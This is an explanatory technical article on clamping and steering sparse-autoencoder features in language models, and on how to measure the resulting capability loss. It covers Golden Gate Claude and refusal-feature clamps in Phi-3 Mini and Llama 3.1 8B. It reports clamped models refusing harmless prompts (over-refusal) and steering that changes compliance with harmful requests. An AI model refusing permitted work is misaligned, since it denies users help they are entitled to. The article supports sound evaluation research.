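# Measuring the Capability Cost of Clamping Internal Features in Deployed Language Models

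## What clamping a feature does to a model

Clamping changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should follow. Along the way it produces activations, long lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results. Some patterns in the activations, called features, track recognisable things such as a mention of a city, a mistake in code, or the refusal of a request. Clamping a feature sets it to a fixed value whatever the input, and the rest of the computation continues from there.

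If a feature is associated with refusal, a developer might be able to make the model refuse harmful requests more often by holding that feature at a high value. This requires no retraining, and an operator could switch it off at any time. But the rest of the network has to work with the altered values on every other task too, including arithmetic and questions about anatomy. The capability cost of the clamp is the loss in performance on these tasks compared with the unmodified model. Its size depends partly on details of the intervention that published accounts often don't distinguish.

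### From steering vectors to Golden Gate Claude

Clamping is one kind of steering, which means changing a model's activations during inference (the running of a finished model) in order to change its behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces one common steering method to work on image generators in 2016. This method averages the activations over pictures with some attribute, subtracts the average over pictures without it, and uses the difference as a direction in which to push the activations. Steering vectors for text followed in 2022, and AI safety researchers began using them in late 2023. All of these methods required the researcher to know beforehand what to look for, and to supply examples or target text.

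In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), in which researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, without specifying any of them in advance. They then clamped some of these features. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on code that adds numbers. When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a function that clearly multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

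That same week the company put the bridge version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend ten dollars, would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross on a foggy day. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and contrasted it with a system prompt and fine-tuning, but users saw less precise effects. *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, describes how a lab member gave sample answers to another Claude model, presented them as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient, and asked for a diagnosis. The second model's report listed confabulation and constant returns to the bridge, along with intact grammar and fluency. The exercise was playful and didn't measure capability,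 but it suggests that a clamped model can write well-formed sentences and be of little use for anything else.

### The residual stream and the features in it

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

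$$x \leftarrow x + \text{layer}(x)$$

This running vector $x$, one per token, is the residual stream. The Bau Lab, in its course notes, credits the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Since layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. In two models examined in *Talking Heads*, earlier layers wrote to small subspaces of the stream that later layers read from, so these subspaces served as channels between layers. A vector added partway through the model therefore enters the same stream that later layers read.

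The individual numbers in the stream mean little by themselves. The working hypothesis in this field is that a network represents concepts as directions, and that it fits in more of these than it has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular to one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns the stream at one layer into a much longer list of values $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero:

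$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the stream from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training penalises both the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the sum of the entries in $z$. The second penalty leads the SAE to represent each token with few nonzero entries. A top-k SAE instead limits the number directly, by keeping the $k$ largest values in $z$ and setting the others to zero.

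A feature is one entry in this list. It has a direction $d_i$, which is the same for every input, and a value $z_i$, which changes from token to token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error, which could account for as much as 35% of the variance.

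Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. The name describes when the feature fires, which may not match its effect when someone forces it on. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, found that steering some features changed kinds of bias that their names did not suggest.

### The clamp, step by step

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the procedure formally. At the chosen layer, and for each token:

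1. Encode the stream $x$ to get the feature values $z$.
2. Replace $z_i$, the value of the chosen feature, by the clamp value $c$. Leave all the other entries alone.
3. Decode the edited list to get a new reconstruction $\hat{x}'$.
4. Pass the result to the next layer, with or without the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ added back.

The option in the last step looks like housekeeping, but it decides what kind of intervention this is. Suppose that the error goes back in. The new stream is then

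$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\hat{x}' - \hat{x})$$

The decoder is a plain sum, and the two reconstructions differ in a single term of it: one contains $c\,d_i$ where the other contains $z_i d_i$. Everything else cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

When a clamp restores the reconstruction error, the other features, the decoder's bias and the reconstruction's inaccuracies all cancel out. The clamp then moves the stream along one direction, by the difference between the clamp value and the feature's original value. Templeton and colleagues clamped features this way at every token of every input, as did O'Brien and colleagues in their main experiments on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft.

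If the SAE's reconstruction error is not added back, the new stream is $x + (c - z_i)\,d_i - (x - \hat{x})$, and the model loses everything the SAE failed to capture, even at tokens where the clamp changes nothing. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024) used this version on LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text. It also applied the top-k step after the edit, so a feature set to a high value could push the weakest of the other features out of the top k. Any drop in ability under such a procedure combines damage from the clamp with damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

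In a small example, the stream has three numbers and the SAE has two features, with directions $d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 0, 1)$ and no bias. At one token, $x = (3, 3, 2)$ and the encoder returns $z = (4, 2)$. The reconstruction is $4d_1 + 2d_2 = (2.4, 3.2, 2)$, which leaves an error of $(0.6, -0.2, 0)$. Clamping the first feature to 10 changes the reconstruction to $(6, 8, 2)$, and adding the error back makes the stream $(6.6, 7.8, 2)$. The short formula gives the same result by adding $10 - 4 = 6$ units of $d_1$ to $(3, 3, 2)$.

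At a second token, $x = (1, -1, 2)$ and the first feature is inactive, so the clamp adds all 10 units and moves the stream to $(7, 7, 2)$. At a third token, $x = (8, 10, 1)$ and the feature is already at 13, so the clamp subtracts 3 units and leaves $(6.2, 7.6, 1)$. A developer who clamps a refusal feature to 10 in the hope of more refusals would therefore weaken the feature wherever it was already above 10.

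Under this formula, an upward clamp adds the most on inputs where the feature is inactive, and these are mostly inputs unrelated to the feature. Suppose a refusal feature reaches 8 on a request for bomb-making instructions. A clamp at 12 adds 4 units there, but it adds the full 12 in the middle of an algebra problem, where the feature is at zero. A larger change isn't necessarily more harmful, since later layers may dampen some changes and amplify others. But most of the change made by an always-on clamp falls on ordinary traffic, so researchers have tried gentler forms such as activation capping, which changes activations only when they leave a set range.

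Clamping fixes a feature's value less firmly than the name suggests. Passing $x'$ back through the encoder would give exactly $c$ only if the feature's encoder weights and decoder direction happen to be compatible. Other features whose encoder weights overlap with $d_i$ would also shift, and any later layer can write along $d_i$ again.

Clamp values are also hard to compare across studies because the units differ. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the highest value the feature reached over the SAE's training data, while O'Brien and colleagues give the raw value. A clamp of 10 therefore means ten times the observed maximum in Claude 3 Sonnet, but a value of 10 in Phi-3 Mini. A clamp of 1 or more in Templeton and colleagues' units can almost never lower a feature, but readers need to know the feature's usual range to tell whether a raw value would. Templeton and colleagues mostly used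 clamps between −10 and 10. The encoder never returns a negative value, but a feature can still be clamped to one, which subtracts its direction. They found that interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range, and suspected this was because related features normally fire together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

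### Adding, multiplying and steering vectors

Much of what the literature calls feature steering is not clamping. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives a common form as $x + \alpha d$, which scales the feature's direction by a constant $\alpha$ and adds it to the stream, regardless of the feature's current value. A third option is to multiply the current value by a factor. For the three tokens in the example, the movement along $d_1$ would be as follows.

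| Value before | Clamp to 10 | Add 10 | Multiply by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 4 | +6 | +10 | +4 |
| 13 | −3 | +10 | +13 |

Clamping a feature and adding to it have the same effect when the feature is inactive. SAE features are inactive at most tokens, which is presumably why writers use the two terms interchangeably. The effects differ on text that concerns the feature, where adding applies the full increase on top of the existing activation and clamping supplies only the difference between that activation and the target value.

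Multiplying a feature's activation, unlike clamping it, changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive and has the largest effect where the feature is already strong. It can still lower accuracy on unrelated tasks, which it should leave mostly unaffected. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied a refusal feature by factors from 100 to 1,000, and accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell at the larger factors. The feature must have been at least weakly active on some of those questions, and multiplying by several hundred made that weak activation large.

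A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the stream, and the arithmetic is again $x + \alpha v$. What differs is the origin of $v$, which usually comes from labelled examples and not from an SAE:

$$v = \text{mean}(x \text{ with the behaviour}) - \text{mean}(x \text{ without it})$$

Templeton and colleagues compared features with vectors built from only a handful of examples each, using seven concepts they had picked because clamping the features had worked. The vectors steered about as well as the features for two concepts and failed to steer usefully for the other five. The researchers tuned the strengths by hand and judged the outputs by eye, and they acknowledged that vectors built from more data might do as well as the features or better.

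Addition has become more common than clamping for SAE features. Wu and colleagues used it for their main experiments on two of Google's Gemma models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) also steers by addition, as does *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses it to raise refusal. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) presents its method as a simplification of Anthropic's and also measures strength in multiples of the feature's maximum, but it adds where Anthropic clamped, so the same setting has different effects. At a token where the feature is already at its maximum, clamping it to five times that maximum moves the stream by four times the maximum, while an addition of strength five moves it by five times the maximum.

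By its own description, Anthropic's bias study, probably the best-known measurement of capability loss from feature steering, used addition rather than clamping. The researchers write that they steered by "adding a constant in the direction of that feature", and they call the approach additive in their closing discussion. Other writers, including Wu and colleagues, often describe it as clamping because the researchers refer readers for precise details to Templeton and colleagues, who did use a clamp. The distinction matters more for the bias scores, where the questions are about subjects such as gender and abortion, than for the general-knowledge scores, where features for those subjects would seldom be active and the two methods do nearly the same thing.

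### The kinds of cost, and the alternatives

When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature at a high value, Phi-3 Mini refused more harmful requests but also did worse on tests unrelated to refusal. Anthropic's bias study found that accuracy fell little within a range of clamping strengths and steeply beyond it. A clamped model can lose knowledge and pick wrong answers to factual questions it used to get right. It can also lose reasoning ability and make mistakes partway through a word problem. It can lose fluency too, though the bridge model shows that a model may well stay fluent after it stops making sense. Clamping a refusal feature can also cause over-refusal, where the model rejects harmless requests. The standard example is "How can I kill a Python process?", which shares only a verb with a violent request.

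A developer who wants more refusals has other ways to get them, and each has costs of its own:

- Prompting adds instructions to the text that the model receives, for example a system prompt telling it not to produce harmful content.
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour, and so changes its weights.
- Refusal training does this with examples or rewards for declining harmful requests; Phi-3 Mini had been through a good deal of safety training of this sort before anyone clamped it.
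- A filter is a separate classifier, or a probe that reads the model's activations, and it blocks inputs or outputs without touching the model's computation.

Any of these can be combined with clamping and with one another, so the practical question is often what a clamp adds to a model that already has some of them.

Finally, clamping requires extra computation. The four steps, if followed literally, run the whole SAE at every token, but the rewritten formula, $x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$, needs only one feature's value and one direction. With a ReLU encoder, computing $z_i$ takes a single row of the encoder's weights and about as many multiplications as the stream has numbers. With a top-k SAE, whether a feature is among the k kept depends on all the others, so the operator must load the entire encoder, as Wu and colleagues note. O'Brien and colleagues used a top-k SAE with 24,576 features on a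 stream of 3,072 numbers. Its encoder needs about 75 million multiplications per token, compared with 3,072 for a single row. Adding a constant vector doesn't require the encoder, since the operator can compute $\alpha d$ once and store it.

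## Setting the baseline, the scale of strength and the tests

Capability cost is the difference between a baseline score and the clamped model's score, so the evaluator first has to choose a baseline. The obvious choice is the unmodified model, run on the same questions with the same prompts and decoding method. If the clamp works through an SAE, the evaluator should also run the model with the SAE in place but no feature clamped, to measure how much the SAE's reconstruction alone changes the scores.

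O'Brien and colleagues published such a run for Phi-3 Mini. With the SAE in place, the model's score fell from 68.80% to 66.46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It rose from 82.50% to 85.67% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 65.00% to 66.25% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

If the reconstruction error is added back, as it was in the researchers' main experiments, running the SAE with no feature clamped should not change the scores, because the reconstruction and its error add up to the original stream. Only rounding or random sampling could then move a score. Gaps of two or three points suggest that the researchers left the error out for this comparison. If so, the gaps reflect the quality of the SAE, and the right baseline for the clamped runs is the untouched model, which they used.

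When a study does drop the error, the SAE-only run separates the loss caused by the SAE from the loss caused by the clamp. Suppose a clamp lowers Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score to 60%. That is 8.80 points below the untouched model, with 2.34 points lost to the SAE and 6.46 to the clamp. On GSM8K, where the SAE happened to raise the score, a clamped score of 75% is 7.50 points below the untouched model and 10.67 below the SAE-only run. An operator deciding whether to deploy the clamp needs the comparison with the untouched model, since users would get the SAE and the clamp together. The split is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a better SAE would help.

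Another control replaces the chosen direction with a random one of the same length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for steering vectors in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 20 random directions at each of 109 settings. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones raised it by almost nothing. Raj used this control to check the effect on the intended answer. Running MMLU under the same random directions would show how much of the capability loss comes from the size of the intervention alone.

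Baselines can also change between runs. O'Brien and colleagues twice measured Phi-3 Mini with a safety-focused system prompt and no steering. The refusal rates on single prompts matched to the decimal, but the average success rate of a multi-turn attack was 29.36% in one run and 71.2% in the other. They attributed the difference to the difficulty of using a language model as judge. Under their strongest clamp, the attack's average success rate was 32.58%, which is slightly worse than the first baseline and far better than the second. An evaluator who relies on such a judge should rerun the baseline alongside every clamped run.

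### Units of strength

A raw clamp value has little meaning outside the feature, layer and model it came from. O'Brien and colleagues clamped refusal features in Phi-3 Mini and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with these results:

| Model | Clamped feature | Raw value | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | none | – | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 20528 and 22373 | 4 | 65.79% | 84.46% |
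| Phi-3 Mini | 20528 | 12 | 57.51% | 76.88% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 22373 | 12 | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | – | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28305 | 4 | 40.04% | 0.38% |

Clamping one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini to 12 lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points, while clamping the other to 12 lowered it by 47. Clamping both features to 4 at once did not lower the score, but in Llama, clamping a single feature to 4 left the model able to solve almost none of the problems. The researchers had trained the two models' SAEs in the same way and on the same layer number.

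This is partly because features differ in how high their values normally go. SAEs can also differ in the length of their directions $d_i$, so one unit of feature value moves the stream further in one SAE than in another. The stream also varies in size between models and usually grows from layer to layer, so a push of a given length may be large relative to the stream in early layers but small in later ones.

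Templeton and colleagues measured clamp strength in multiples of the feature's highest observed value, which accounts for differences in natural range between features. But that maximum comes from a single token and depends on how much text the researcher searched. A longer search can raise it but not lower it, so the same clamp may be five times the maximum in one study and four times in another.

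Percentiles of the feature's natural range are more stable, because a single outlier token barely changes them. But they can't specify values above the observed maximum, and Templeton and colleagues usually needed values beyond the natural range to get an interesting effect. Percentiles therefore suit gentle clamps and caps better than strong clamps. Researchers who report a percentile also need to say whether it includes zeros, because for a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, the 99th percentile over all tokens is zero.

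Steering vectors have their own natural ranges. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered two larger open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, towards honesty and compassion. When they added a constant vector, they defined one unit of strength as the average distance along the direction between contrasting answers, such as honest and dishonest ones. For a method that moves tokens to a target position, they set the target in standard deviations from the average honest answer.

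None of these units takes account of the size of the stream. Relative strength does, by dividing the length of the change by the average length of the unmodified stream at that layer, $r$. For a clamp,

$$\text{relative strength} = \frac{|c - z_i|\,\lVert d_i \rVert}{r}$$

and for an added vector the numerator is $|\alpha|\,\lVert v \rVert$. Raj reports strength in this form, and in one experiment held it at 0.20 across four models and seven depths, which meant setting $\alpha = 0.20\,r / \lVert v \rVert$ afresh each time. If the stream has an average length of 40 and the vector a length of 5, then $\alpha$ is 1.6.

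To see the units side by side, take two imaginary features whose directions have length one, and clamp both to 12.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest observed value | 8 | 30 |
| Average length of the stream | 40 | 120 |
| Clamp of 12, as a multiple of the maximum | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Clamp of 12, as relative strength where the feature is inactive | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Clamp value for a relative strength of 0.20 | 8 | 24 |

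The clamp pushes feature A well outside its natural range but keeps feature B well within its own. To match A's relative strength of 0.30, the operator would have to clamp B to 36, which is 1.2 times B's maximum.

A clamp moves the stream less where the feature is already active, so its relative strength varies from token to token. For feature A, it falls from 0.30 at inactive tokens to 0.10 at the feature's maximum. A careful study would report both the relative strength at inactive tokens and the average over ordinary text. In many models, the first token has a far longer vector than the rest, and including it inflates the average length $r$ and makes every intervention look weaker than it is.

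Relative strength predicts some kinds of damage better than others. Across 56 settings, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the loss in ability to predict ordinary text, where 1 would mean that both rank the settings identically. The correlation with losses on GSM8K was 0.57. Relative strength makes studies comparable, but the tests are still needed because two pushes of equal size in different directions can do quite different amounts of harm.

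### Which tokens to clamp

A model first processes the prompt and then writes the response one token at a time. An operator can clamp during either stage or both. Templeton and colleagues clamped every token, while Raj steers from the start of the answer to its end. Herbster and colleagues steer either all tokens or only generated ones, and tune this choice along with the layer and the strength.

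Clamping the prompt changes how the model represents the question, since every later token draws on the altered ones. Clamping only the response leaves the question intact at that layer but alters every token of the working and the answer. The difference affects some tests more than others. An MMLU prompt with five solved examples often runs to several hundred tokens, while the response is a few tokens or a single letter. A worked answer to a GSM8K problem can run to a hundred tokens. A response-only clamp therefore affects very little of an MMLU item but all of a GSM8K solution, so it could barely change the MMLU score and still severely lower the GSM8K score.

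In a conversation, earlier answers become part of the next prompt. If the clamp applies only to responses, the activations from those answers stay clamped if the server has stored them, but not if it recomputes them from the text. Two deployments with the same stated settings can therefore behave differently. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the evaluator should also state whether the clamp covers the reasoning, the final answer or both.

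### Target behaviour and refusals

SteerScope is the widest set of tests for steering so far. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* to test 23 methods, including SAE steering, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Eleven of its 15 measures concern side effects. The researchers put these eleven on a common scale and average them, which makes methods easier to compare but can hide a large loss on one measure. A clamp that takes 60 points off one measure and leaves the other ten unchanged has an average loss of only 5.5 points, so the results need to list each test separately.

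The tests must also measure the target effect, since a clamp that doesn't reduce capability may not change the target behavior either. To test refusal, O'Brien and colleagues used harmful prompts from XSTest and Wild Guard. The XSTest prompts are blunt, and Phi-3 Mini refused 90.50% of them without clamping, which left little room for improvement. The Wild Guard prompts often hide the request in a role-play or a hypothetical, and the model refused only 58.33% of them without clamping.

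A broken model can still have a high refusal rate. When the researchers clamped another Llama feature, number 22992, to 8, they recorded refusals on 87.67% of Wild Guard's harmful prompts, but the model answered only 1.66% of MMLU questions correctly. At this setting they recorded refusals on 0.11% of Wild Guard's harmless prompts, down from 56.72% at a clamp of 6. That drop looks more like a misprint, or the result of running a classifier on gibberish, than a recovery. Someone should read a sample of the outputs before trusting any automatic count of refusals.

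The format of the test also matters. Raj chose steering strengths using multiple-choice questions, then had a language model score free-text answers for refusal from 0 to 4. Models steered towards refusal averaged 2.51, slightly below the 2.62 of the unsteered models. If users will type requests and read replies, the target test should also use free-text requests and replies.

Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts. XSTest supplies questions such as how to kill a Python process, while Wild Guard's harmless prompts include elaborate role-plays that resemble attempts to trick the model. Clamping feature 28305 in Llama to 2.5 raised refusals of harmless Wild Guard prompts from 3.07% to 11.85% but left refusals on XSTest at 8.00%, so an evaluator using only XSTest would have missed the increase. (O'Brien and colleagues also give the XSTest figure as 60.65% in their summary of this experiment,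 but that is exactly the GSM8K accuracy at the same setting and is probably a copying error.) The refusal rate also depends on how answers are classified, and their XSTest runs counted partial refusals as full refusals.

Refusals need testing even when the clamp targets something else. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering towards other traits can also change how readily a model complies with harmful requests. False refusals need their own test because an evaluator can't infer them from the other tests. When Yang and colleagues ranked steering methods on each measure of side effects, the ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

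### Knowledge and multi-step reasoning

MMLU detects lost knowledge, and its breadth helps to show whether the loss is general or confined to a few subjects. What counts as a wrong answer depends on the scoring method. O'Brien and colleagues let the model write a reply and extracted a letter from it. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the candidate answers, a method that always produces an answer. With feature 22992 clamped to 6, Llama scored 3.69% on MMLU under the extraction method, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Most of the replies must have contained no usable letter. Scored by probabilities, the same model might have come out near 25%, which would have hidden its inability to answer in the required form. An evaluator who can run both methods should report both scores, because the gap between them distinguishes lost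 knowledge from lost control of the output.

One knowledge test isn't enough to measure even the loss of knowledge. Raj also used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The greatest loss was usually on MMLU for Llama 3.1, but often on HellaSwag for the other three models.

Clamping hurts multi-step reasoning more than recall. Clamping feature 28305 to 3 lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.95% to 53.13%, but its GSM8K score fell from 78.85% to 7.05%. Part of the reason may be that errors compound. If a model gets each step of an eight-step solution right 95% of the time, it solves 66% of the problems, but at 70% per step it solves only 6%. This is a rough picture, because real models sometimes catch their own mistakes. Raj found a smaller gap. At settings chosen to lose no more than 3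 points on the three multiple-choice tests, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, though with only 64 problems the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

GSM8K is easy by current standards, so a strong model may keep solving its problems after losing the ability to solve harder ones. Yang and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems, but only its easiest level. On harder tests, small models fail most of the questions even without clamping, so their scores can't fall much further. Yang and colleagues suspect that this floor effect hid some of the damage in the smaller of their two models, which has 2 billion parameters. The most informative problems are those that the unclamped model usually solves, but not easily. For a strong current model, that means competition mathematics or graduate-level science, with a token limit high enough for a complete solution.

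### Fluency, repetition and answers that never end

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Raj ran the steered models over 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text and found that perplexity rose by 6.63% on average. The test takes little compute, needs no judge and is sensitive to small changes. But it uses text that people wrote, so it doesn't measure what happens when the model builds on its own output.

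Herbster and colleagues reversed the test by having the unsteered model score text written by the steered model. This detects sentences that are unlikely under the unsteered model. However, repetitive text can still score well, because a sentence becomes very predictable once it has appeared several times.

KL divergence compares the two models' predictions for the next token directly. If $p_0$ is the untouched model's distribution over possible tokens and $p_c$ the clamped model's, then

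$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_c) = \sum_{w} p_0(w)\,\log \frac{p_0(w)}{p_c(w)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the clamp lowers the probability of the likelier one from 0.9 to 0.6. The KL divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$. An operator can compute this on ordinary traffic because it doesn't require correct answers. But a switch between two equally good synonyms counts just as much as a switch from a right number to a wrong one. Raj used KL divergence for a stricter control, scaling random directions until they disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vectors did. The real vectors still had a far larger effect on the target behaviour.

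For longer text, most researchers ask another language model to judge coherence. In SteerScope, the judge scores fluency as 0, 1 or 2 from at most 128 generated tokens. Its instructions are to disregard relevance and informativeness, so a fluent but wrong answer gets full marks. The judge comes from AxBench, where its ratings correlated at 0.58 with people's, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. It is therefore about as good as a single human rater, but single raters are not very reliable on this task.

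Counting repetitions can reveal problems that a coherence score misses. Herbster and colleagues ran conversations of five and ten turns and recorded how often the steered model reused a sentence, or a run of four words, from an earlier turn. In the honesty conversations, all three of their methods kept coherence close to the unsteered level, but adding a constant vector produced noticeably more repetition than the two gentler methods. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation gets longer, so the count needs an unsteered baseline at each turn.

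Some clamped models keep writing until they reach the token limit. Raj generated free-text answers with a limit of 2,056 tokens and reran those that hit it with a limit of 4,096. Each of the 288 comparisons covered the model steered up, steered down and left alone. Twelve of them (4%) still contained an unfinished answer, and Raj removed these before judging. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and seven came from steering it away from refusal, a condition with only 24 prompts, so the model failed to finish on 29% of the prompts in that condition. Dropping such cases makes the remaining scores look better than the model's real performance, so the evaluator should report the share of unfinished answers for each condition. Multiple-choice tests can't detect the problem, and neither can a judge that is shown only 128 tokens.

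### Instructions, code and agents

A steered model can write fluently but ignore the request. On the smaller Gemma model, one of the strongest methods that Yang and colleagues tested lost 0.07 points out of 2 on fluency but 0.48 on relevance to the instruction. Their relevance score measures only whether the reply is on topic. To test instruction-following in more detail, they used IFEval, whose prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or format. IFEval doesn't measure the quality of the content. AlpacaEval, which Herbster and colleagues used, does so by having a judge compare the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's. A win rate below 50% indicates that steering made the answers worse.

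Yang and colleagues also repeated the relevance test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after fitting the methods on English data. Relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods, so an English-only test would understate the loss for many users.

Neither SteerScope nor the studies by O'Brien and colleagues and by Raj include coding tasks or agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Both belong in the tests for a deployed model. Code has to be exact, so a clamp that is harmless in prose may break a program, and running the program's tests would show whether it does. An agent makes many decisions in a row and reads back the results of earlier ones, so errors can build up. An evaluator could measure the share of tasks completed and count malformed tool calls, refusals partway through a harmless task, and runs that hit the step limit.

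When steering targets a behaviour that affects an agent's score, a change in the score may reflect the change in behaviour, a loss of capability, or both. Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players, towards honesty. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one method and to 80% with another. The researchers take this as evidence that the steering reduced deception, and it probably did, but the win rate would also rise if the steering made the impostors play worse in other ways. Applying the same steering to the honest players, who have no need to lie, would show whether it also makes a model worse at the game.

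## What is lost as the clamp is raised

When O'Brien and colleagues raised the clamp on a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the first large gains in refusal reduced the model's capabilities much less than the last small ones. They worked mainly with feature 22373. In preliminary runs, the model's answers mostly did not change until the clamp value exceeded 10, so they ran their main tests at 10, which they considered the best balance, and at 12, for operators who put refusal first.

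| Phi-3 Mini, feature 22373 | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.60% | 36.40% | 45.60% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |

Clamping at 10 raised refusals on harmful prompts by 32 points and lowered MMLU by 10 points and GSM8K by 13. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added only 5 more points of refusals and lowered MMLU by another 23 points and GSM8K by another 34. MMLU fell about 0.3 points for each added point of refusals up to a clamp of 10, and 4.2 points for each one from 10 to 12. The researchers found no refusals among the clamped model's answers to the benchmark questions, so over-refusal doesn't explain these losses.

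Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 35 points at a clamp of 10, slightly more than refusals of harmful ones. The gap between the two refusal rates, a rough measure of how well a model's refusals track harm, was 52 points without a clamp, 50 at a clamp of 10 and 28 at 12. At 10, the model therefore refused far more prompts of both kinds but was no better at telling them apart.

### The exchange rate in Llama 3.1 8B

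The researchers tested more settings on Llama 3.1 8B, so their results show the tradeoff between MMLU score and refusal at each step. For feature 28305, the last column gives the MMLU points lost for each point of refusal gained since the row above.

| Clamp | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | MMLU lost per point of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% | – |
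| 0.5 | 63.93% | 3.92% | 67.56% | 83.32% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 67.51% | 5.40% | 66.84% | 83.93% | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% | 0.24 |
| 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% | 63.38% | 76.57% | 0.59 |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% | 1.25 |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% | 2.64 |
| 4.0 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 40.04% | 0.38% | 5.82 |

Both refusal columns are for Wild Guard. A clamp at 1.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.0 points and lowered MMLU by 2.4 points, with no loss on GSM8K. MMLU fell further at every step. Going from 2.5 to 3.0 raised refusals by another 2.3 points, but the model solved about 700 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems.

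A moderate clamp also made Llama's refusals more selective, which didn't happen in Phi-3 Mini. The gap between Llama's refusal rates on harmful and harmless Wild Guard prompts grew from 57 points to 68 at clamps of 2.0 and 2.5, then shrank to 60 at 4.0. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the refusal rate stayed close to the baseline up to a clamp of 3.0 and reached 15.20% at 4.0.

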